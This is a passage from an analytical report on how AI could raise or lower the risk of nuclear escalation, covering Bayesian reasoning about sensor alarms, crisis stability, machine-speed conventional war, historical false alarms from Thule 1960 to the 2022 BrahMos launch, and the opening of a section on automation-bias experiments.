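A hypothetical sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. In quiet times, the chance that an attack is under way at any given moment is 1 in 100,000. Out of ten million such moments, an attack would be under way in 100. The sensor would detect 99 of these attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm in quiet times therefore means about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

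If a grave crisis raises the prior chance of attack (the chance before any alarm) to 1 in 100, the same sensor would detect 99,000 real attacks in ten million moments and give about 9,900 false alarms. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack would then be about 91 per cent.

A second sensor, which works by different physics, detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. In the crisis, the odds after the first alarm are ten to one that an attack is under way. If the second sensor stays silent, under Bayes' rule the leader multiplies those odds by the chance of silence during an attack (10 per cent) divided by the chance of silence without one (99 per cent). The odds fall to about one to one, or a 50 per cent chance of an attack.

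| Evidence | Quiet times (prior 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor gives an alarm | about 1% | about 91% |
| Second sensor then stays silent | about 0.1% | about 50% |
| Second sensor also gives an alarm | about 47% | about 99.9% |

As with the flagged launchers, the answer depends heavily on the starting rate, which here is a political judgement. Moving from quiet times to a crisis multiplies the starting odds of attack by about a thousand. To raise the probability that an alarm is real from 1 to 91 per cent in quiet times by improving the sensor alone, engineers would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million. Whoever supplies the figure of 1 in 100 therefore affects the answer as much as a thousandfold improvement in the sensor would.

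A leader who gets an estimate from a forecasting program may also count the same evidence twice. For example, the program may have already raised its estimate because missile launchers left their garrisons, and the leader may then raise it further for the same reason.

The sensor may also perform worse in a crisis than it did in testing. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge in making AI safe for nuclear decisions. Forces disperse and jam each other in a crisis, and peacetime training data includes little of this. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to 1 per cent, the chance of attack after the first alarm alone would be 50 per cent instead of 91.

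Waiting is valuable because a second sensor's silence is evidence against an attack, but only once that sensor could have detected one. In Blair's schedule, radar silence means nothing at minute 8 but is strong evidence by minute 15. A president who gives the order at minute 14 may be acting on a 91 per cent probability that the attack is real, when waiting another minute would have changed that to 50 or 99.9 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, launching would start a nuclear war by mistake half the time.

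AI could undo the benefit of having two sensors by merging their data. If one program cleans the data from both the satellites and the radars, a fault in it could make the same harmless pattern look like missiles in both. The screen would then show two sensors in agreement and a 99.9 per cent chance of attack. But the second alarm would only repeat the first, so the true chance of attack would still be 91 per cent. The chance that nobody had attacked would be one in eleven, rather than one in nine hundred.

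In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp ask whether the United States should extend its two-sensor rule to algorithms by using two independent AI systems trained on different data. Higgins suggests something similar. However, Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train early-warning algorithms on simulated attacks. Two programs trained on different simulations could still share an error if the people who wrote the simulations made the same assumptions about what an attack would look like.

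### Fear of striking second

A leader who expects an attack can also order a nuclear strike before any alarm. Horowitz describes a relationship as strategically stable if two sides that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

A country is under pressure to strike first when it expects to suffer less harm by striking than by waiting. Suppose it expects to suffer harm A if it strikes first and harm B if its opponent does, and let p be the chance that the opponent will attack if the country waits. If waiting does no harm when no attack comes, the expected harm from waiting is p × B. This is greater than A when p is greater than A / B.

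When both sides have forces that can survive an attack, striking first spares a country very little harm. If it would reduce the harm only from 100 to 95, a leader would need to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming to justify striking first on this basis. If it would halve the harm, the leader would need to be only more than 50 per cent sure. The opponent can make the same comparison, and each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Few leaders would make this calculation, and many would see a moral difference between suffering a nuclear war and starting one, but the comparison shows why vulnerable forces are dangerous even when nobody wants a war.

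Faster decisions make it harder to wait. If an attack takes two days of visible preparation, a frightened government can spend the first day asking questions. If software lets the opponent's staff plan the attack and assign targets in two hours, the government can't count on seeing anything beforehand. It may have to choose between acting on suspicion and risking a surprise attack. AI that helps find launchers and submarines is a separate cause of the same fear, since it changes A and B even if nobody decides faster.

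The argument applies to some pairs of states much more than to others. Chambers and colleagues think the United States might consider striking a moderately sized arsenal, such as North Korea's, before it could be used. They judge that a large-scale strike on Russian or Chinese nuclear forces would most likely bring the United States harm out of proportion to its interests, because enough of those forces would survive to retaliate. In extreme cases, they think, the United States might still attack part of those forces.

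### Conventional war at machine speed

Armed forces want AI partly because it could let them act faster than an opponent can decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation as ways AI could make people more likely to choose war.

Two navies in a tense strait could end up fighting even though each officer approved something defensible. Suppose one side's drone moves in to identify a ship. The other side's software classifies the approach as an attack run and recommends jamming, and an officer agrees. The first side's software then classifies the jamming as the start of a strike.

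If each exchange takes six hours, while staffs assess what happened and seek permission to respond, ten exchanges take two and a half days, which gives foreign ministers time to speak. If software cuts each exchange to twenty minutes, all ten take less than three and a half hours, and the ministers may not have time to arrange a call. These figures are invented and probably overstate the effect, because AI speeds up analysis more than physical tasks such as moving ships and reloading weapons.

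A faster conventional war could make a country's nuclear posture more dangerous even if its nuclear forces use no AI. Horowitz argues that leaders who expect to lose such a war too quickly to make a reasoned nuclear decision, or who expect the enemy to kill them early in it, have an incentive to adopt launch on warning or predelegation. He adds that time pressure pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements.

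Leaders might also start such a war too readily. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed what scholars call the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons may not prevent limited fighting between two states that can destroy each other. James Johnson reconsiders the idea in *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, using fictional scenarios of AI-enabled conflict. A government that relies on mutual fear to keep a war small needs enough control over the fighting to stop it, and machine speed could take that control away. Fictional scenarios can make such a sequence plausible but can't establish how often it would happen.

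### Entangled targets and misread signals

Fast targeting makes entanglement more dangerous. An officer who knows which batteries and radars have a nuclear role might be able to check fifty proposed strikes a day. If software generates five hundred, his headquarters has to delay most of them or let them go ahead unchecked.

A strike on a shared system can also leave the country it hits less able to check an alarm. In the crisis example above, the radar detected no missiles, which reduced the chance of attack from 91 to 50 per cent. Suppose the enemy had destroyed that radar in a conventional strike the day before, because it also guided air defences. A destroyed radar detects nothing whether or not missiles are coming, so its silence would no longer be evidence against an attack. The leader would still face a 91 per cent chance of attack, with no radar reading to wait for. He may also suspect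 that the enemy destroyed the radar to prepare for a nuclear strike, which would raise the figure further.

Governments in a crisis also signal through restraint. A navy might hold its fire for a day to show that its government wants to stop fighting. The signal works only if the other side notices the pause and believes that someone in authority ordered it. If the other side's forces respond within minutes, they may attack again before any of their ministers hears of the pause. Speed can also change how the other side interprets a delay. If a government usually responds in ten minutes, six hours of silence may look like preparation for something worse, even if its ministers are spending those hours arguing for a ceasefire.

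The wording of a software alert can also change how a government interprets another country's signal. In their War on the Rocks article, Scharre and Depp imagine software that detects a missile being fuelled and could report either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". If the crew was fuelling the missile as a warning, a leader who reads "preparing to launch" would misunderstand the signal.

### Machine-made scenarios and what leaders imagine

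Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, could affect which futures leaders consider possible. Staffs have long written scenarios to prepare for surprise. These describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. If a program attaches a percentage and an animated map to each one, leaders could easily mistake the scenario for a forecast.

Escalation might begin with a staff asking a model every day during a crisis how the opponent could act next. The model often returns a version of the same scenario, in which the opponent fires missiles at an air base. After two weeks the scenario is familiar to the leaders, although the repetitions come from one model and add no evidence. The leaders disperse their aircraft as a precaution. The opponent's staff, perhaps using similar software, thinks the dispersal is preparation for an attack and moves its missile launchers.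 The first side's model then includes the launcher movements in its scenario and gives the attack a higher probability.

The effect on a later alarm could be large. A leader who puts the prior chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 50 per cent after an alarm from the first sensor. If two weeks of vivid scenarios have raised his prior to 1 in 100, the same alarm should raise it to 91 per cent, even if he has learned nothing new about the opponent.

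The texts models learn from may make this worse. Historians and strategists have written a great deal about crises that escalated, while wars that were quietly avoided leave less to study. A model trained on this record could therefore produce escalation more readily than restraint. Researchers can test this by running models through simulated crises.

Leo Keay expects the opposite effect on leaders. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, he describes running a language model through hypothetical crises hundreds of times under varying conditions. He wants to map the paths a crisis could take, and thinks such a tool shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts. Staffs today examine a handful of scenarios, and he suggests AI could examine millions. He considers it risky to refuse this help, because nuclear theory rests on a small number of historical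 crises.

Keay is persuasive about peacetime planning, when analysts can pick out the unusual scenarios and ask why they turned out as they did. In a crisis, somebody has to choose which scenarios the president sees. He might read three out of a million, and a program that selects the three most likely could easily give him three versions of the same scenario.

### The case that AI buys time

Most writing on this subject emphasizes the dangers. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), describes a chatbot search that found several hundred works on AI and nuclear weapons published since 2022. Excluding articles about the US military's views and about arms control, he found the sentiment "predominantly negative", especially because of concerns about accidental or inadvertent escalation. A chatbot search is a rough way to survey a literature, and the authors could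 be wrong even if most of them agree.

The first argument that AI could reduce the risk of escalation is that it could provide earlier warning. Messmer argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, because it can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse data more comprehensively. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, says that even a few minutes matter a lot to a president deciding whether to retaliate or wait. The gain could be much larger if the warning came before any launch, because a day's notice would help far more than three minutes. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of the signs that an opponent is about to act, so that advisers can start preparing options sooner.

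AI might also reduce false alarms. In the invented example, eliminating nine of every ten false alarms would raise the probability that an alarm during a crisis is real from 91 to 99 per cent. More important, each false alarm avoided is one fewer occasion for a terrible mistake. People make errors too, and Horowitz notes that the errors of tired, angry or poorly trained people cost lives in war. Space War's *By 2040 artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* reports that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, think AI could eventually make fewer errors than people and so become stabilising.

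AI might also help leaders understand a crisis better. Software could show that an alarming convoy follows the same route every spring, or that nobody has moved warheads. Chambers and colleagues want better tools for presenting such information to a president, because a leader who understands the situation sooner has more time to decide how to respond.

Faster decisions can also deter an opponent. Chambers and colleagues worry that an opponent might use a nuclear weapon in a regional war because it expects the United States and its allies to respond too slowly. If the opponent knows that the allies can decide quickly, it has less to gain from using the weapon. In this case, faster decisions would make escalation less likely even if nobody got more time to think.

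A state that is sure it can retaliate later has less reason to launch now. Scharre and Depp expect AI to increase that confidence by making second-strike forces more resilient. They note that even the Soviet Perimeter system was in theory meant to let leaders take their time, though it also created a new way for an accident to lead to nuclear war.

Governments also have reasons for caution. Horowitz observes that leaders dislike limiting their choices about escalation and that armed forces want weapons that work, so he doubts that many would hand early warning to an algorithm they couldn't test properly. He also thinks the fear of rapid conventional defeat may be exaggerated, because nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war has gone badly. He admits that this argument is weaker when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, since a conventional attack could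 then put nuclear forces at risk.

According to the outline of his talk, ANU's *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), the international relations scholar Benjamin Zala would instead judge AI against the growing importance of strategic non-nuclear weapons, separate the different risks it poses, and ask how it might restabilise relations between nuclear-armed states. Non-nuclear weapons such as long-range conventional missiles can already threaten command posts and launchers. On this comparison, the alternative to a crisis with AI is a crisis with the same missiles and slower, less well-informed staffs, which could be worse.

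### The premises that decide

Both cases are possible, and Horowitz doubts that there is yet enough evidence to choose between them. He thinks the answer depends mainly on how confident states are that they can retaliate. The more confident they are, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed.

This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. Chambers and colleagues call the US nuclear posture "highly survivable" and still recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly, because they think it deters attack. So even a very confident state may give the saved minutes to its forces. A government's instructions to its officers on how to respond to an early warning matter as much as whether its missiles would survive an attack.

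The theory also depends on how much people trust AI. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first and, once it has improved, to underrate it for a while. An officer is therefore likely to accept a false alarm early in that cycle and may ignore a correct warning later, so the same program could raise the risk of war in one decade and lower it in another. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn studied the question for RAND in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, using the examples of software that tracks targets and software that leaders trust as an adviser on escalation. According to the abstract, as reproduced on the website OODA Loop, AI could worsen the strains on nuclear stability by 2040 even if technical progress is modest. Lohn warned separately of pressure to use AI before it is mature.

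The order in which armed forces apply AI to different tasks may matter most in the near term. The benefits optimists describe come largely from better early warning and more resilient nuclear forces, while most of the routes to escalation involve conventional targeting, intelligence and planning. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear applications are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. If other nuclear-armed states have similar priorities, conventional forces will speed up before leaders get better warning.

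## Past cases of automated warning and delegated authority

Officers have had to judge computerised warnings of nuclear attack since 1960. The warning systems in these cases did not learn from data, but the officers had the same problem as a staff that uses AI. They had a few minutes to decide whether to believe a threat shown on a screen.

### The moon over Thule

In September 1960 a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, began scanning for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. On 5 October it picked up echoes from the rising moon and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015) describes a signal that a massive Soviet attack was under way, with a certainty of 99.9 per cent.

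The official histories describe a calmer reaction. The radar watched the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the moon entered the lower beam and took 20 minutes to reach the upper one. The computer never predicted where anything would land, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, did the same. They put the minimum warning from these radars at close to 15 minutes, so a real missile could have landed in less time than the moon took to reach the upper beam.

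In a popular version of the story, an officer at NORAD asked where Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely. Khrushchev was there that week, but neither history mentions the officer's question in its account of the alarm.

Engineers stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. Maintenance equipment and vehicles driving near the radar then caused false alarms, and later satellites and their debris did too. Each fix removed a cause that had already triggered a false alarm.

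### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

By the late 1970s American warning staff had plenty of practice at dismissing alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) count 78 conferences held in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The president joined only at the next level, a missile attack conference, and nobody had ever convened one.

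Four alarms reached the middle level between January 1979 and June 1980. In one, a falling rocket body registered on a radar in Oregon as a submarine-launched missile. Another came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train troops. One of them appeared to be on a path that could end in the United States, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The other two alarms came from faults in NORAD's own computers.

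On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The fullest official account is Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real, so the president did not have to join. By then fighters were scrambling, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

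Other accounts of that day are more alarming. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had the records, though he also had a reason to reassure the president. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way, which fits Brown's report much better.

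*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that staff were testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow moved to the live display. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The familiar explanation that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake is therefore too simple. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one.

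That article takes its title from a story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. In it, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learns by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles are coming, and is a minute from calling the president when a third call cancels the alarm. Gates dates this to November 1979, but it may have happened the following June, when a false alarm did begin in the middle of the night.

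At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which saw nothing, but in less than two minutes SAC had still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Defense Secretary Brown to President Carter, reports that SAC's display then changed to 2,020 land-based missiles. It also reports that, twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

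A cheap chip caused the false alarm. It was in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other headquarters. NORAD sent such messages constantly to check that the lines worked, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending.

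Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different headquarters saw different attacks. The officers still needed half an hour to close the matter. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. The conference prompted more activity, including the takeoff of an airborne command post in the Pacific after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A program installed to catch it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

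When SAC crews started their engines on a warning that officers already doubted, they were following deliberate policy. Bombers on the ground would not survive an attack, so SAC raised their alert on any indication of one, "however unlikely", in the words of a June 1980 Department of Defense memorandum. The policy was tolerable because crews could shut the engines down again. SAC could even launch bombers and recall them, which Wainstein and colleagues note was not possible with missiles.

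The two senators denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, saying that people had judged the data correctly at every step. But in 1985 the GAO, Congress's auditor, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations had been tenser. Such a coincidence was plausible, because the Kuril launches had caused a separate alarm only eleven weeks before the chip failed. With real missiles in the air, the satellites would have detected launches, whereas during the chip failure they showed none.

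Hart and Goldwater also raise the opposite danger, that officers busy tracing a false signal might not have recognised a real attack that came just after it. Brown had a similar worry, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored.

### What Petrov decided

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the data. He had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

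According to the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for *The Dead Hand* (2009), the warning system sent its signal up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov reported by telephone that he judged the signal to be wrong. Popular accounts instead present him as the only person between a faulty computer and a nuclear war. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats his later statement that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

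He had several reasons for it. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew that the system was new and unreliable, and colleagues watching the satellite's optical picture saw no launches. Ground radars could not detect missiles until they had risen above the horizon, and when that time came, the radars detected nothing. His first reason was the weakest, because an attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might well have begun with a handful of missiles.

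If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had to decide whether to act on it. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that they would have launched on a satellite signal alone, because Soviet procedures called for further confirmation. He is probably right, but nobody has published the orders or records that would settle it. The leaders were certainly afraid. According to a speech by Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's "main objective" from 1981 was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Andropov was the country's leader by the time of the false alarm. Petrov therefore spared frightened people a decision, which was important even if they would have decided correctly.

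### Authority given in advance

Someone senior could be reached during each of these alarms, but President Eisenhower worried about an attack in which no one could be. He approved advance authority for nuclear use in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had detailed instructions. Declassified versions allowed them to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against attack, and to retaliate for a nuclear attack on it, if there was no time to get a decision from the president or his successor. The instructions also covered some attacks on American forces abroad.

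No machine took part in this arrangement, but its safety depended on warning and communications, because a commander had to judge both that an attack was real and that he could not reach Washington. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Soviet military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. This was more worrying because, according to the National Security Archive, the heads of American nuclear forces took it for granted by the mid-1950s that they should strike first if they learned that a Soviet attack was coming. Eisenhower's instructions did not authorise that, but an isolated general who held such a view might not have clearly distinguished an attack that had begun from one that was about to. Kennedy left the delegation in place, and no commander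 is known to have come close to using it.

The Soviet submarine B-59 shows how isolation can affect a commander who has a weapon but no instructions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers tracked B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the crew had been out of contact with Moscow and did not know. The air aboard was hot and foul. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was supposed to get Moscow's permission before firing it, but nothing physically prevented him from firing without permission.

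Accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing the torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later said that Savitsky lost his temper under water and ordered the crew to prepare it. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, recalled that the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with lights and gunfire, and Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered an urgent dive. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and persuaded him to stop. There is little evidence for the common claim that three officers had to agree to a launch and that Arkhipov cast the only vote against. In both accounts, the submarine had no electronic warning to check, and another officer who read the same events more calmly corrected the captain.

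The Soviet Perimeter system combined delegation with automation. According to the National Security Archive, which draws on Hoffman, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch command rockets once certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders. The rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

Several former Soviet officers and designers have described this arrangement, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that Perimeter still existed. There is much weaker evidence that it can launch without anyone's consent, as the nickname "Dead Hand" suggests. Hoffman's sources told him designers had considered a fully automatic version and the leadership had rejected it. Russia has not released the documents, so outsiders do not know whether the officers in the bunker could refuse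 to launch, or how the system has changed since the 1980s.

Those officers might provide less of a safeguard than Petrov did, even if the choice is really theirs. Petrov could compare the computer's report with an optical picture, radar data and what he thought the Americans would do. A crew sealed underground after losing contact with Moscow would have little information beyond the system's own sensor data.

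### Vincennes and Patriot

The nuclear cases all ended without a shot. Two conventional weapons gave their crews even less time, and people died.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, correctly tracked the airliner climbing at an ordinary speed. But a sailor had picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian fighters, apparently from another aircraft on the ground, and the crew labelled the airliner an F-14. Some of them then told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. He told his superior, who did not object. The ship shot down the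 airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its recordings contradicted the crew's reports. It suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort the data unconsciously. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. Correct information was therefore available on both ships, but Rogers heard the wrong version from people he trusted. The F-14 label had probably caused the misjudgment before anyone read out an altitude.

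During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after wrongly reporting missiles. Patriot can engage missiles almost without human help. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing on its radar. The aircraft's electronic identification failed to show that it was friendly, and the battery lacked the communications to ask other units. The crew had about a minute, believed they were the target, and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after radars produced a false missile track. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were.

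John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied why crews had come to trust the system so much. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes what he calls undisciplined automation, in which engineers automated one task after another because missiles arrive too fast for people to do the work, but gave little thought to what remained for the crew. Operators now watched the system search for targets, classify them and work out how to engage them, and could intervene if it went wrong.

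Hawley considers supervising Patriot's software harder than classifying aircraft by hand. To override a wrong classification, an operator has to be alert after hours of inactivity, know how the software reaches its conclusions, and work out an alternative in seconds. People are bad at staying alert on long watches, and operators who never classify aircraft by hand gradually lose the ability to notice a wrong classification. Tests in the 1980s had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army trained crews mostly in routine drills, which left them with little preparation for such errors in 2003.

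The circumstances also made a false identification likely. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything the radars detected was friendly, so even a fairly accurate classifier could often be wrong when it flagged a threat. The crews, however, had trained for heavy missile attacks.

The Patriot operator had formal authority to stop an engagement. Hawley's analysis suggests that this authority was of little use without practice, knowledge of the system and time. An army can provide or withhold all three, whatever its policy on human control.

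### A missile into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile flew for less than seven minutes, nearly four of them in Pakistani airspace, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. After an inquiry, it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

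Pakistan's air force correctly tracked a real missile, but its sensors could not show that the launch was a mistake. That information was in India, and Indian officials did not use the available hotlines to share it while the missile was in flight. Pakistan's commanders had less time than American officers took in 1979 to conclude that the attack they had been warned of was imaginary, and the matter was settled only when the missile crashed.

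It helped that the countries were not in a crisis and that there was only one missile. In the middle of a war, a commander would have had a few minutes to decide whether a single fast missile heading inland was aimed at an air base, a command post or no target at all. Better classification software could have identified it as a BrahMos more quickly, but that probably would not have done much to reassure him.

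### Who corrected whom

| Case | Source of the error | Time | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Moon echoes in a new radar | About 15 minutes' warning | No predicted impacts |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | Judged false in under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty chip | Doubted within minutes, closed after 32 | Empty sensors, absurd and conflicting numbers |
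| Petrov, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | A few minutes | His judgement, then silent radars |
| B-59, 1962 | Signals mistaken for an attack | Moments, after hours of pursuit | Another officer |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | Under 4 minutes | Nothing, until after the shooting |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Software misclassified an aircraft | About 1 minute | Nothing, until after the shooting |
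| India and Pakistan, 2022 | Accidental launch | Under 4 minutes in Pakistani airspace | The missile landed harmlessly |

People corrected machines when they had something to check them against. In 1979 and 1980, they caught a computer's false warnings by comparing them with data from the sensors. The direct links that carried data from some satellites and radars to several headquarters mattered more than individual courage or good sense. After the chip failed, SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare that direct feed with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers. NORAD installed a screen that showed what it was sending to others.

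Disagreement between headquarters was also useful. In June 1980, officers realised that the data were false partly because SAC and the Pentagon saw different attacks. In 1985, the GAO listed among the system's problems that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Fixing this would make sense for most purposes, but it could also remove the kind of disagreement that helped to expose the faulty chip.

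The outcomes depended on more than how much time people had. Petrov and Rogers both had a few minutes, but Petrov was in a bunker and risked nothing by waiting for the radars. Rogers thought an aircraft was about to attack his ship, and the Patriot crew thought a missile was coming for them. People who believe they will die if they wait tend not to look for more evidence. SAC also feared losing its bombers if it waited, so it chose a first step that it could reverse.

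No machine stopped a person from making a mistake in any of these cases. Aegis could have done so on the Vincennes, where it showed the correct altitude but nobody acted on it. If software had detected the conflict and warned the captain that the aircraft his crew reported as descending was climbing, it might have saved 290 lives. This is one of the better arguments for decision support, and the software would not need to be sophisticated. But the captain would have to trust it over his own sailors, and Patriot crews who had grown used to trusting their system shot down friendly aircraft.

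### What the cases leave out

Readers cannot estimate from this list how often people catch a machine's errors. The nuclear cases are known as false alarms that did not lead to war, and if one had, few people would have been left to study it. The conventional cases drew attention because people died, whereas crews who correctly held fire seldom face an inquiry. This selection exaggerates the contrast between careful nuclear officers and careless air defence crews.

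Many American documents cover the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, though censors removed parts of them. Petrov's story depends mostly on what he and his colleagues said years later. The same GAO report found in 1985 that false alarms "have not stopped", and Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in the 1990s about later failures that had not triggered alerts.

It matters as much that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not come during a military confrontation, though relations with Moscow were bad at the time. Officers already believed an attack was very unlikely, which made the alarms easier to doubt, as in the invented sensor example. B-59 is the only case here from the height of a nuclear crisis, and its outcome depended on one captain's temper and the presence of one passenger.

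Older automation also failed in ways that people could recognise. In 1980, a row of random twos made warning displays show that missiles had hit the Pentagon, although everyone there was still alive. A modern decision-support system is less likely to make such an obvious error. If it misreads a troop movement, it may produce a plausible paragraph with a map and a probability, which would match everything else on the screen because the same software prepared it all. The officers of 1980 had three reasons to disbelieve their displays, and two of them, the senseless numbers and the conflicting screens, would no longer apply.

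## Experiments and wargames with people

Experimenters decide when the machine is wrong, so they can measure how often people catch its errors. They can also give one group advice from software and another group the same advice from a person, or run the same invented crisis with and without AI.

Research on whether and how AI affects military decisions is recent. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg wrote in *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) that relatively little work had explored the question. Few researchers study it, and Horowitz is an author of three of the main experiments done since.

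### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, after the participant answered, an adviser recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The adviser was either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". Participants read either that it had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

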